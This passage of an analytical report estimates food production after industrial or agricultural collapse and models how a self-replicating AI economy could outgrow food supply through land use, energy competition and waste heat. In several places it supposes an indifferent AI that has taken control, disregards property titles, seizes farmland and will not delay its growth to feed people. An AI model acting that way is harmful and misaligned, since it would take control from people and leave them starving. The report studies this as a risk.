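The United States has enough cattle, in number, to replace its tractors. Its farmers have about 155 million hectares of cropland and would need some 31 million working animals, or one for every five hectares. Richards puts the country's herd at 92 million. But hardly any of these cattle have ever pulled a plough, and few farmers own a yoke or know how to use one. The year of stored diesel would give people some time to make tools and train animals. Without animals, people would have to farm with hoes, as many African farmers already do. One person can cultivate perhaps one hectare this way, so farming all that land would take most of the American workforce.

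Wood could keep some engines running. Wood heated with too little air to burn completely gives off carbon monoxide and hydrogen, which an ordinary petrol engine can burn after some modification. Around a million vehicles in Europe ran on wood gas during the Second World War. By a rough calculation, replacing all the oil that farms use would take 400 million tonnes of dry wood a year, about a fifth of what foresters now cut. Building millions of gas generators without electricity would be harder than supplying the wood. An electromagnetic pulse might also have destroyed the electronics in modern engines.

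Farmers would have to find other sources of nitrogen. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues suggest growing far more peas, beans and peanuts, whose root bacteria take nitrogen from the air. Human waste would help too. Richards uses a figure of about 4.5 kilograms of nitrogen per adult per year, so eight billion people would produce up to 36 million tonnes, about 30% of what synthetic fertiliser supplies. Farmers in China and Japan used human waste for centuries, but it spreads disease unless people compost it well.

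People can also get protein from leaves by pulping them, pressing out the juice and heating it until the protein curdles. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that Nigeria could feed between 3.9 and 18.1 million people with protein from its farms' leftover leaves and stalks, partly by using it as animal feed. They consider this an upper limit, since some leaves are poisonous and nobody has tested most of the others. The protein is also bitter and takes a lot of work to make.

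Hunting and gathering could feed only a small fraction of today's population. The world's wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes in total. If half of that is edible and provides 1,500 kilocalories per kilogram, it would feed eight billion people for less than a day. Before farming began, perhaps five million people lived on wild food. That is a thousand times the forecasting tournament's 5,000-person threshold, but people foraging today would first have to compete with billions of others for the same food.

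### How many people could this feed?

If the world lost 48% of its cereal harvest, cereals would still supply about 1,870 kilocalories per person per day, down from 3,600 now, which is enough for 7.1 billion people. If farmers kept a tenth for seed and a fifth of the rest spoiled, the harvest would feed about 5 billion. If yields fell by 75% everywhere and farmers had to keep a fifth for seed, it would feed about 2.2 billion. Potatoes, beans and other crops would add to these totals. These estimates assume that people eat all the grain and cattle live on grass and straw.

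Denkenberger and colleagues start from a pre-industrial yield of about 1.3 dry tonnes per hectare and conclude that farmers could still feed everyone. At that yield, a hectare would feed seven people, so today's 1.6 billion hectares of cropland would feed 11 billion, or about 8 billion after subtracting seed and waste. That is just about enough, but every hectare, including those that now grow cotton and coffee, would have to produce a staple food.

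History gives a safer minimum for how many people could be fed. In 1900, before factories made nitrogen fertiliser from the air, the world had about 1.6 billion people. Farmers then had much less cropland than there is today, but they had railways, steamships and a lifetime of practice.

Transport may limit survival more than yields do. Feeding the about 37 million people in Greater Tokyo would take 3.9 million hectares, almost all the farmland in Japan, at the 2 tonnes per hectare assumed earlier for maize without fertiliser. Denkenberger and colleagues propose fitting ships with sails, hauling food with animals and using shortwave radio to tell people what to do. Many city dwellers would probably have to walk to the food instead, as Icelanders walked to the coast in 1784.

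A small group would have far less trouble feeding itself. Even with yields of half a tonne per hectare, 5,000 people could live on 21 square kilometres of fields, as long as they had seed and could protect the crop.

### Living off what industry leaves behind

In two appendices to his report on the loss of agriculture, Richards asks how small groups might survive if society collapsed after every crop had died. This scenario is harsher than losing industry alone, but it is relevant to people who have lost both industry and farmland.

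Abandoned industry would contain plenty of energy. More than 31,000 American gas wells each produce enough methane to grow bacteria that could feed over 10,000 people. Keeping a power station running would be much harder. A typical generator stator, the fixed part in which the current forms, lasts about two years, and a circuit breaker lasts four. Even with modern suppliers, replacements take 8 to 18 months to obtain.

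The United States also has about four million standby generators, but a new one would wear out after one to three years of continuous use. Richards calculates that they would use up the country's diesel in less than a day if they all ran at full power. He appears to have read 13.5 kilowatt-hours per gallon as 13.5 gallons per kilowatt-hour. The correct answer is about nine days, which doesn't change his conclusion. Solar panels are a better choice because they last 25–30 years and need no fuel, though the inverters that make their power usable last only 10–15 years.

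Making sugar from wood would run into a different problem, the need for large amounts of sulphuric acid. America's largest plant for making ethanol from inedible plant fibre could make enough sugar to meet the calorie needs of 1.2 million people, perhaps with only a few dozen staff. But with the process Richards considers, it would use about 240,000 tonnes of the acid a year.

Stored grain would be much easier to use. In September, when stocks are lowest, the average American grain store outside farms holds enough to feed 1,000 people for more than 20 years, or 5,000 for four and a half. Grain can keep for over ten years in cool, dry conditions, and people have stored it that long in underground pits without electricity. In a warm, damp building, it may spoil in less than a year. The stores would feed survivors for years only if most of the population had died or left before eating them.

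The foods a group could produce for itself without crops are unreliable:

- Oyster mushrooms need 5–10 tonnes of wood to feed one person for a year, and in one study 30% of attempts produced nothing.
- Termites use less wood, but a person would have to eat about 119,000 a day, from more than 100 colonies that each take around five years to mature.
- Duckweed could feed one person from about 100 square metres of well-fertilised pond, but ordinary American fresh water contains so little nitrogen that 1,000 to 10,000 might be necessary.

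Richards thinks some groups near the sea might live on fish indefinitely if marine life survived. He compares survivors' position to that of early hunter-gatherer groups, many of which seem to have died out.

### Starving beside food

People can also starve while food is available, as the economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981). He used "entitlement" for the food a person can legally obtain by growing it, buying it, working for it or receiving it from others. A person starves when their entitlement is too small, whatever the country's total supply.

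Sen's best-known example is the famine in Bengal, then part of British India, which began in 1943 and killed between two and three million of its roughly 60 million people. He calculated that the food supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there had been no famine. But wartime spending and panic buying drove up the price of rice, which roughly tripled between December 1942 and August 1943, while rural wages rose much less. Farm labourers and fishermen suffered the most. Sharecroppers, who were paid in rice, and farmers who owned their land did better. The government made sure that workers in Calcutta's war industries had cheap food.

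Sen's critics, including Peter Bowbrick and Mark Tauger, reply that Bengal really was short of rice. Officials often estimated harvests by eye, and Tauger points to records from research stations where a fungal disease destroyed much of the rice in late 1942. Japan's conquest of Burma had also cut off imports. If the critics are right, Sen greatly underestimated the shortage, and a government that blamed hoarders instead of importing grain would have made the famine worse.

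But a larger shortage would not explain why labourers died while landowners lived. The Minnesota volunteers survived for six months on half their usual food. Many Bengalis were already underfed, but far fewer would probably have died if they had shared the loss equally, even if it was a quarter of their food. The most plausible account is that a shortage helped to raise the price of food, and people's entitlements largely determined who could pay it.

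About 95% of Bengal's people survived the 1943 famine, because most still had land, rice or work that someone valued. In an AI economy, almost everyone's work could lose its value at once.

### When machines do the work

An employer has no reason to pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same job. Suppose a robot costs $20,000, lasts 20,000 hours and uses five cents of electricity an hour. Its total cost is $1.05 an hour, so an equally capable person could earn at most $10.50 in a ten-hour day. If the robot cost a tenth as much to buy and run, the limit would be about $1 a day.

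If machines become better than people at everything, people might still find work, but it might not pay for their food. Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which is that people can gain by specialising in whatever they do least badly, even when machines do it better.

Matthew Barnett, then at the research organisation Epoch AI, argued in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that the supply of AI workers could grow much faster than the supply of other things production needs. A simple model shows how this could lower wages. Suppose output depends on technology A, the number of human and machine workers N, and a fixed stock of land and minerals R:

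output = A × N^0.7 × R^0.3

The wage is what one more worker adds, or 0.7 × A × (R/N)^0.3. If the number of workers, N, grows a thousandfold, wages fall to about an eighth of their former level unless technology, A, becomes eight times as productive. Technology might improve that much, so the model shows only that wages could fall.

Something similar happened to horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the late 1910s to about 3 million by 1960. Owners bred fewer of them because they cost more to feed than their work was worth, not out of ill will.

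Machines could also compete for land, as they do in Critch and Tsimerman's story. By a rough calculation, a hectare of solar panels in a sunny place generates about 900 megawatt-hours a year, worth $27,000 at $30 per megawatt-hour. A hectare of maize yielding 8 tonnes brings in about $1,600 at $200 a tonne. The panels' owner has to pay for them out of the $27,000, but could still offer far more rent than a farmer.

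People would not need much money to compete, however. Even if rent rose to the full $27,000, a hectare that feeds 37 people would cost each of them about $2 a day. Without fertiliser, it would feed only nine people, at about $8 each a day. Rents could rise further if machines could be used on the land more profitably. Having no income at all is the greater danger, because people could not then afford even cheap food.

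People could have an income without working. Those who own land or shares would grow richer as the AI economy expanded, and governments could tax that economy to support everyone else. At $2 a day, food for eight billion people would cost $5.8 trillion a year, which is about 5% of what the world economy now produces and would be a much smaller share of a larger economy. Robots might also make food cheaper, though its price would still have to cover the land and energy used to produce it.

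These are good replies as long as people control their governments. The poorest half of the world owns only about 2% of its wealth, so most people would depend on transfers or charity. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over those roles, governments would have less reason to serve them. If an indifferent AI were in control, a share certificate or a land title would have value only to the extent that the AI chose to honour it.

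People who grew their own food could live without wages or welfare. Small farms support about two billion people, many of whom eat much of what they grow. They would need land and water that the AI economy wasn't using, and weather that suited their crops. Whether an AI would deliberately remove them is a separate question.

### What each food needs

The table sorts the main foods by what has to keep working for people to produce them.

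| Food | What must still work | Climate it can tolerate | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein from gas or hydrogen; crops under lamps | Power, factories, spare parts | Almost any | As long as the industry does |
| Sugar from wood | Mills, chemicals, logging | Almost any | Until usable wood runs out |
| Relocated crops; plastic greenhouses | Trade in seed, fertiliser and plastic | Cool and dim, but with a growing season | Indefinitely |
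| Farmed seaweed | Boats, ropes, trade | Dim light, suitable sea temperature | Indefinitely |
| Crops grown by hand or with animals; leaf protein | Land, tools, seed | Close to what the crops have now | Indefinitely |
| Herding, fishing and foraging | Skill, open land and water | One that suits wild plants, livestock or fish | Indefinitely, for small numbers |
| Stored grain; mushrooms on logs | Dry storage or shelter | Dark, and cold if people can keep warm | Until the grain or wood runs out |

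The renewable foods that need the least industry generally depend most on the climate. A factory can control the conditions inside a tank, using the energy and equipment described in the previous section, but a farmer with an ox depends on the weather. Resilience to the loss of industry therefore does little to protect people from a changed climate, and an AI economy could cause both at once.

Stored grain and mushrooms are exceptions because they need neither industry nor sunlight, but they use up stocks that nobody could replace if plants stopped growing. Dead wood for growing mushrooms would last longest. Richards estimates that if every tree in the United States died, people could keep harvesting usable wood at the present rate for almost 24 years. A small group would use far less, so its wood would probably rot before it was used up.

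## Can food production grow as fast as an AI economy?

Some foods can multiply much faster than an automated economy probably could at first. Farmed seaweed can more than double in a month and bacteria can double within hours, while most estimates of the economy's doubling time are around a year. But industry has to supply the ropes and boats for seaweed farms and the tanks, chillers and power for bacteria, so the growth of food production depends largely on who gets industry's output.

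### How fast machines could copy themselves

Today, extra factories are of little use without extra workers to run them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. If robots and AI did all the work, factories could make the workers too, and nearly all output could go into expansion. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Damon Binder, 2026) estimates that such an economy could double its physical output roughly every year, with no new technology beyond the automation.

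Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth that such a set of industries can sustain. At that rate, all the industries grow together, and their output divides into three parts:

output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + new equipment

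Suppose factories that make $100 of goods a year spend $45 on materials and $10 on replacing worn-out equipment, which leaves $45 for expansion. If it takes $75 of equipment to make $100 of goods a year, capacity grows by 45/75, or 60% a year, and doubles in about 14 months. For an economy with hundreds of industries, a computer searches for the mix that grows fastest. That mix contains far more machinery, metal and construction than today's economy, and few consumer goods.

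Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) estimates that an AI economy would double in 9 months to 1.2 years, depending on how many hours a week the factories run. The estimate includes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates that the doubling time falls to between four and eight months if firms adapt existing methods to robots. Firms would stop building offices, use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to some older methods that need more labour but less equipment. These savings are less certain because they depend on how cheaply engineers could build each kind of machine.

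Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar also arrived at about a year, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They used two methods:

- American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the worth of their physical capital, which implies a doubling time of two years. Running factories day and night under better management could shorten this to a year or less.
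- A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months. The cost of building new factories lengthens the doubling time to one or two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back to about one.

They say "a few years" elsewhere in the note. Their agreement with Binder is also weaker support than it looks, because they credit him and a colleague with suggesting the first method.

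Better technology could speed up growth. Davidson and Hadshar use animals as a guide to how fast complex machines might copy themselves. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they treat a doubling time of days or weeks as an upper bound on speed. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder calculates how long a minimal solar power system would take to generate the energy used to build it and its factories. He finds that after decades of engineering advances, the energy supply could double in ten days to a month. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains and might slow the rest of the economy.

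### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy has few robots and makes too little machinery to grow at these rates immediately. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* begins with a simple model in which investors put a fixed share of the existing economy's output into an automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. The time until total output has doubled is

T = ln(1 + gk/s) / g

where g is the automated sector's growth rate, k is the capital needed per unit of yearly output, and s is the share invested. Investing 13% of output doubles the economy in about five years, while investing only 0.1% takes about twelve. The small difference comes from compounding, which soon matters more than the size of the initial investment.

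Binder then models 71 industries separately. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because rapid growth requires far more of them than the country now makes. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the important industries. If the economy reinvests half its output and new plants take six months to start working, utility output doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. The number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

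This calculation is a good guide to what would limit growth at first, but it assumes that industry keeps using average American methods as it grows to several times its present size. Binder himself expects new technology to transform production within a few doublings. Input-output tables have worked for smaller changes. In 1945, the economist Wassily Leontief used them to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was within a couple of percentage points.

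### What could slow it down?

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. One of their main reasons is that tasks that resist automation could hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026) call these tasks "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In an early draft, they estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have missed 87% of their productivity growth through 2023, even with the same improvements in machines.

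Binder replies that workers freed from other tasks could do the ones that remain. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, provided people could learn the remaining jobs. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, or just over two if people had to do one task in five. An AI that still needed human workers would also have a reason to feed them, at least until it could automate their jobs.

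Computer chips might be one such weak link. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* thinks the most advanced chip factories could be too complex to expand quickly, however much anyone spends. Binder doubts it, because chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but he says he has not studied the question in detail.

Factories also take time to build. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Delays reduce fast growth more than slow growth. By the simple equation in Part 3, a six-month delay would cut growth of 60% a year to 47%, and growth of 200% to 113%. So even much more productive machines would not double the economy every few weeks unless builders could also work much faster.

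Regulation could delay growth further. Part 3 assumes that advanced AI removes all regulatory delays, but the summary of Forethought's podcast with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, claims roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. Binder argues that countries that refused the technology would fall behind those that allowed it. But regulation would not slow an indifferent AI that already had control.

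Energy is a tighter constraint, especially without fossil fuels. With today's solar panels, Part 4's maximum growth rate falls from 115% to 48% a year, which lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to 17. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that explosive economic growth is impossible, because greater efficiency leads people to use more energy and the physical limits tighten quickly. Thermodynamics does limit how large an economy on Earth can become, and the heat would affect the climate before that limit was reached, but it does not rule out the first few doublings. Five doublings of today's 20 terawatts would give 640 terawatts, about half a percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

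### Which premises hold in late 2026?

The estimates describe an economy that doesn't yet exist. Binder wrote in August 2026 that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. But he thought AI was still far from being able to do all human cognitive work, and his attempts to automate his own job had failed.

Robot hardware is closer than robot control to what the estimates assume. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. Newer systems that learn from recordings of people operating machines can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but they are far from being able to build a power station or repair a smelter without help. No existing industry can make all its own machines and workers.

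Prices for simple robots are already in the right range. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. A $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it could do the job of a $30-an-hour worker around the clock. Forethought estimated in 2025 that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. The world's stock of all robots had most recently taken six years to double.

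The timeline below therefore starts at an unknown future date, when full automation has arrived.

### Food and industry over five years

Month 0 in the table is when people decide to produce emergency food and an AI economy of size 1 starts to grow. The food times come from estimates in earlier sections and mostly assume working industry, a quick start and a loss of sunlight.

| Month | Food stocks and new foods | AI economy, doubling yearly | AI economy, doubling every two years |
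|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rationing can start within weeks; world stocks would last 6–12 months | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | World stocks run out on the lower estimate; sugar from wood begins to contribute substantially | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | First harvest of cold-tolerant crops moved towards the equator | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 12 | World stocks run out on the higher estimate; seaweed farms approach full output (9–14 months); gas-fed bacteria supply about 2% of calories on the fast estimate | 2 | 1.4 |
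| 22 | American stocks from September run out; earliest full output from protein plants that copy an existing design | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 30 | A first protein plant has reached full output on Richards's fastest schedule; García Martínez's fast estimate has such plants already meeting the world's protein needs | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 36 | Simple greenhouses reach their technical maximum; hydrogen-fed bacteria meet protein needs on the fastest estimate | 8 | 2.8 |
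| 42 | Protein plants begin to reach full output on a normal construction schedule (42–50 months) | 11 | 3.4 |
| 54 | Gas-fed bacteria meet the world's protein needs on García Martínez's slow estimate | 23 | 4.8 |
| 60 | Earliest date for the same goal if plants cost what Synonym Bio's quotes suggest | 32 | 5.7 |

Rationing, relocated crops and seaweed could all make a difference within about a year, by which time an economy that doubles yearly would have doubled once. Factory food takes longer, and by then the economy could be 4 to 30 times its original size. The gap between food production and the economy would be smaller if the AI economy had to start from today's industry, because in Binder's model electricity would only just have doubled by month 52.

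People might start preparing later than month 0. Suppose an AI economy would ruin farming at a certain size, and people began preparing when it was a tenth of that size. They would have 3.3 doublings left, which is 80 months if the economy doubles every two years, 40 if it doubles every year and 13 if it doubles every four months. In 13 months, they could perhaps set up seaweed farms but not protein factories. If the economy doubled every ten days, they would have about a month, which is enough time to start rationing but do little else.

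### Competition for crews, gas and power

The first few years of a boom would be a bad time to build food factories. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods. Idle factories would reopen and more people might take factory jobs. But a protein plant and a robot factory would need the same welders, steel and compressors, and the robot factory might pay for itself within a year or so.

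Food production and the AI economy would also compete for energy. Feeding everyone on gas-fed bacteria would take around a third of the energy the world now uses, mostly as natural gas, which could also power the AI economy's expansion. A writer on solar power already warns in Scientific American (*AI's Power Needs Will Destroy the Renewable Energy Revolution*) that data centres threaten to use up the gains from cheap solar electricity.

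Food plants that grow gas-fed bacteria need chillers, and so do data centres. Feeding the United States on these bacteria would take about 60 years' worth of American chiller sales. If production doubled every year and all the chillers went to food plants, manufacturers would need about five and a half years to make enough. If only 1% went to food plants, it would take 12 years.

A small share becomes sufficient within those 12 years because production grows so quickly. If production stayed at today's rate, 1% of the chillers would take 6,000 years to add up to enough.

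The cost of the plants also shrinks relative to the economy. If García Martínez's estimate is doubled to match Synonym Bio's quotes, enough gas-fed plants to supply all the world's calories would cost about $12 trillion, a tenth of what the world economy now produces in a year. In an economy 32 times as large, that would be about 0.3% of a year's output, and running the plants would take about 1% of the economy's energy.

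Building the plants would take about a tenth of a year's output from an economy of today's size. If that economy otherwise reinvested everything, it would lose about a tenth of a year's growth, a delay of about five weeks. For an economy 32 times as large, the delay would be about a day. Leaving farmers their land and sunlight would cost even less, as long as the climate remained suitable.

### Who directs the machines

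Fast growth could therefore end a famine or make one worse. If people controlled an economy that doubled every year, they could build many food factories and, after a few doublings, hardly notice the expense. Binder thinks such an economy could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American within about a decade of full automation. He expects politics to be a bigger obstacle than physical limits.

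His model doesn't show that this would happen, because it assumes that people keep consuming as much as they do now. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, he explains that a planner interested only in growth "would stop producing essential goods and services", so he requires the planner to keep producing them, a requirement that an indifferent AI would not have.

Growth would not stop because people had no money to buy anything, either. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* asked who would buy so many goods. Another compared the situation to automated factories on an alien planet, which could keep multiplying whether or not the native creatures wanted their products.

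A slower AI economy would give people more time, but it could still take the gas, equipment and land they needed. An AI that would burn the biosphere to gain about ten days of solar collection, as Soares imagines, would hardly accept a five-week delay to build food factories. If it didn't value people at all, it wouldn't accept even a day's delay. People would then have to produce food with their own labour and whatever land, tools and sea the machines left them. Seaweed and potatoes would still grow as fast as conditions allowed, but the AI economy's growth wouldn't help people plant more.

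## What changes if the disruption keeps growing?

Emergency foods are meant to feed people until normal harvests return. After a nuclear war, the soot would mostly clear within about a decade, which limits how long stocks and emergency foods would have to last. There would be no such limit if an AI economy kept doubling. If the damage doubled along with the economy, being able to survive twice as much of it would give people only one more doubling time.

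### How fast soot clears

Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, compared two climate models of the standard case of 150 million tonnes of soot. In both, the world cooled by more than 8 °C. The older model kept the soot particles at a fixed size and gave them an "e-folding" lifetime of 4.6 years, the time in which the amount falls to 37% of its starting value:

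soot after t years = 150 million tonnes × e^(−t/4.6)

About 50 million tonnes of soot would remain after five years, 17 million after ten and 6 million after fifteen. In the newer model, the particles clump together and fall out faster, but the first few years are even colder. Joshua Coupe told Eos, a science news magazine, that volcanic haze lasts one to two years because it absorbs little sunlight, while soot from a nuclear war could last up to a decade.

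A much larger shock lasts only slightly longer. With a lifetime of 4.6 years, the soot halves every 3.2 years, so twice as much soot delays recovery by 3.2 years. The delay may be even shorter in practice. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* reports simulations of the impact that killed the dinosaurs, with 20 to 2,600 million tonnes of soot, and temperature and rainfall gradually recovered within about ten years in every case. In *Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary*, the largest amount cut sunlight by 85–90% and kept the land very cold for five years, compared with two years for 500 million tonnes. A temporary shock can still cause extinctions, as that impact did, but conditions should improve for anyone who survives the worst years.

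### Food planning without a recovery

Food models depend on this recovery. Harvests improve again within the ten years that Rivers and colleagues simulated. Pham and colleagues list how long the effects last among the uncertainties in their emergency diets.

In the earlier example, a country whose harvests cover 20% of its needs could meet 40% of them for five years by spreading out a year's worth of stored food. Over ten years, the same stores would raise the share to only 30%. If the harvests never recovered, the stores would add almost nothing in the long run.

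If the harvest keeps shrinking, no share of the population can eat indefinitely. A harvest that starts at 20% of needs and halves every year would provide a total of about 0.3 years of food for everyone, or 1.3 years with the stores. A small group could live on this for much longer, but grain rarely keeps for more than about ten years.

### How waste heat would build up

The figures in this part come from a rough calculation, not a published study. People now use about 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Spread over the whole planet, that is 0.04 watts per square metre. Each additional watt per square metre eventually warms the surface by about 0.8 °C, a standard estimate that includes feedbacks such as extra water vapour in the air. Today's waste heat therefore warms the surface by only about 0.03 °C.

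Sherwood and Huber estimate that 10 °C of warming would make nearly half the habitable land lethally hot at times. That much warming would take 12.5 watts of heating per square metre, about 320 times today's waste heat. Energy use would have to double a little more than eight times to produce it.

The sea delays the warming. To heat the top 100 metres of the ocean by 1 °C in a year takes about 9.2 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface. If energy use doubles every year, the warming soon doubles every year too, and

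warming = heat ÷ (1.25 + 9.2 × 0.69)

The 1.25 is the extra heat Earth sends into space for each degree of warming, and 0.69 is the growth rate of an economy that doubles yearly. The bracket comes to about 7.6, so warming the planet by 10 °C now takes 76 watts per square metre, or about 11 doublings.

| Year | Energy use (terawatts) | Heat (watts per square metre) | Warming so far | Eventual warming if energy use stays at that level |
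|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 | Under 0.01 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 5 | 640 | 1.3 | 0.2 °C | 1 °C |
| 8 | 5,100 | 10 | 1.3 °C | 8 °C |
| 9 | 10,200 | 20 | 2.6 °C | About 16 °C |
| 10 | 20,500 | 40 | 5.3 °C | Too high for this formula |
| 11 | 41,000 | 80 | 10.5 °C | Too high for this formula |

The first few doublings change very little. By year 8, waste heat has warmed the planet by roughly as much as greenhouse gases have so far. Half of the total warming by year 11 happens in the last 12 months. Land would probably warm faster than the table shows, because it stores less heat than the sea, and places near the industry would warm faster still.

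The last column shows that ending growth might not be enough. If energy use stopped rising in year 9 but stayed at that level, the sea would keep warming, with about two-thirds of the remaining warming happening within seven years. If the machines shut down, their heat output would stop at once and the planet would start to cool, whereas carbon dioxide would keep trapping heat for centuries.

If highland refuges, shelters and better crops let people survive 20 °C of warming instead of 10 °C, they would have one more year in this model. Surviving 100 °C, if that were possible, would give them 3.3 more years. With a slower economy that doubles every two years, 10 °C of warming takes about 20 years to arrive, and doubling people's tolerance adds two years. If the economy doubles every four months, that warming arrives in about four years, and doubling tolerance adds four months.

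### Published estimates

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, asked how long any technological species could keep using more energy on a planet like Earth. They balanced incoming sunlight and waste heat against the heat the planet radiates:

warming ÷ T = (1 + 4Q ÷ ((1 − A) × S))^¼ − 1

Here T is the starting temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C), Q is waste heat per square metre, A is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects (30%), and S is the 1,360 watts per square metre of incoming sunlight. The exponent is divided by four because a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature.

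If waste heat equals 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, this formula gives about 0.7 °C of warming, while the figure of 0.8 °C per watt gives 1.9 °C. The formula leaves out climate feedbacks, and Balbi and Lingam say it probably underestimates the warming. They compared it with an earlier climate simulation of the heat that industry in the United States and western Europe might release in 2100. In that case, the formula gave 0.36 °C of warming and the simulation gave 0.44–0.54 °C.

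They consider three danger levels. Warming of 6 °C might be enough to cause a chain of extinctions, as species lose others they depend on. At 12 °C, heat stress would make large areas uninhabitable for people. At about 42 °C, so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that the planet could lose its oceans to space. By their formula, which ignores the delay from the ocean's slow warming, warming would reach these levels after today's energy use had doubled about 9, 10 and 12 times.

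Only three doublings of energy use therefore separate a possible collapse of ecosystems from the loss of the oceans. Balbi and Lingam conclude that energy use growing by 1% a year would make a planet uninhabitable in under 1,000 years. At that rate, these three doublings take about two centuries, which leaves time to notice the danger and respond. If the economy doubled every year, they would take three years.

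### Where would the energy come from?

Fossil fuels could not power all this growth. Proven reserves of coal, oil and gas hold roughly 4 × 10²² joules. An economy that started out using 20 terawatts and doubled its power use every year would use them up in five to six years. By then, waste heat would have warmed the planet by only about 0.2 °C, while the carbon dioxide from the fuel might add about 1.5 °C. Harder-to-reach deposits might extend the supply by a few years and cause far more warming. To reach the later rows of the table, the AI economy would need fusion, reactors that breed their own fuel, or power beamed from space.

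Solar power on the ground adds less heat than power from fuel because Earth would absorb most of that sunlight anyway. It still adds some, because dark panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) therefore goes too far when it calls solar power thermodynamically safe because Earth would absorb the sunlight anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case of perfect panels, solar power adds 30% as much heat as the same amount of power from fuel, which would delay a given level of warming by 1.7 doublings of power use.

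Real solar panels add heat on bright ground because they absorb more sunlight than the ground would. If a desert reflects 35% of sunlight, and panels reflect 5% and turn 20% into electricity, each unit of electricity comes with 1.5 units of extra heat, compared with about 2.5 from a nuclear or coal-fired power station. Over the dark open sea, the extra heat would be close to zero.

### Land taken by industry

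Solar power also takes up land. In a sunny place, panels generate about 10 watts of electricity per square metre on average, so 20 terawatts would need almost 200 million hectares. That is 1.5% of the land outside Antarctica, and slightly less than the area of maize that could feed everyone. If power use doubled five times, the panels would still cover less than half the land. A sixth doubling would cover nearly all of it, and two more would cover the sea as well.

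If the industry left the 210 million hectares of maize until last, it would run out of land only about nine days sooner. But covering the rest of the land with dark panels could eventually warm the planet by about 6 °C, so the climate of the maize fields would still change. An indifferent AI might also take farmland early because the land is flat, accessible and close to power lines.

Farmers could retreat to poorer or more remote land for a few doublings. People who needed only a hundredth as much land would gain little time, because the last hundredth would disappear about five days after the rest.

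### Would growth stop, or leave Earth?

According to Balbi and Lingam, a species whose energy use grows in this way might destroy itself, stop the growth, or move its industry into space. They add that growth might cause a collapse short of extinction, which would cut energy use and let the planet recover. A human economy would slow down in such a collapse because it needs living workers and customers. An AI economy that could run without people would no longer have this limit, though it would still slow down if heat damaged its machines.

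Moving industry into space would let it grow without heating the Earth, which Zhu and Zhu compare to quarantining the heat. They caution that cooling is difficult in space because heat can escape into a vacuum only as radiation. Large data centres in orbit would need radiators covering several square kilometres, and each data centre would have to run long enough to make up for the heat of its launch.

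An AI might move most of its industry to space because there is far more energy and room there, but it might not do so in time to save people. Computer chips often run at 70 °C or more, and factories could keep working in air that would kill anyone outside. If the AI moved only when the heat began to hamper its machines, that might be one or two doublings too late for people.

Zhu and Zhu warn that unconstrained AI growth could exceed Earth's heat limit, and give the example of AI production ten times the size of today's human-run economy. They do not estimate the limit. If the AI economy used ten times as much energy as people do now, its waste heat would eventually cause about 0.3 °C of warming. Such an economy could still do great harm through its emissions or land use.

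An AI could also cool the planet with shades in space or reflective particles in the air. To cancel 80 watts per square metre of waste heat, it would have to block about a third of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Many crops could still grow in the remaining light. If the waste heat doubled again, the AI would have to block two-thirds, and before the heat could double once more, even blocking all sunlight would not be enough.

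### Collectors around the Sun

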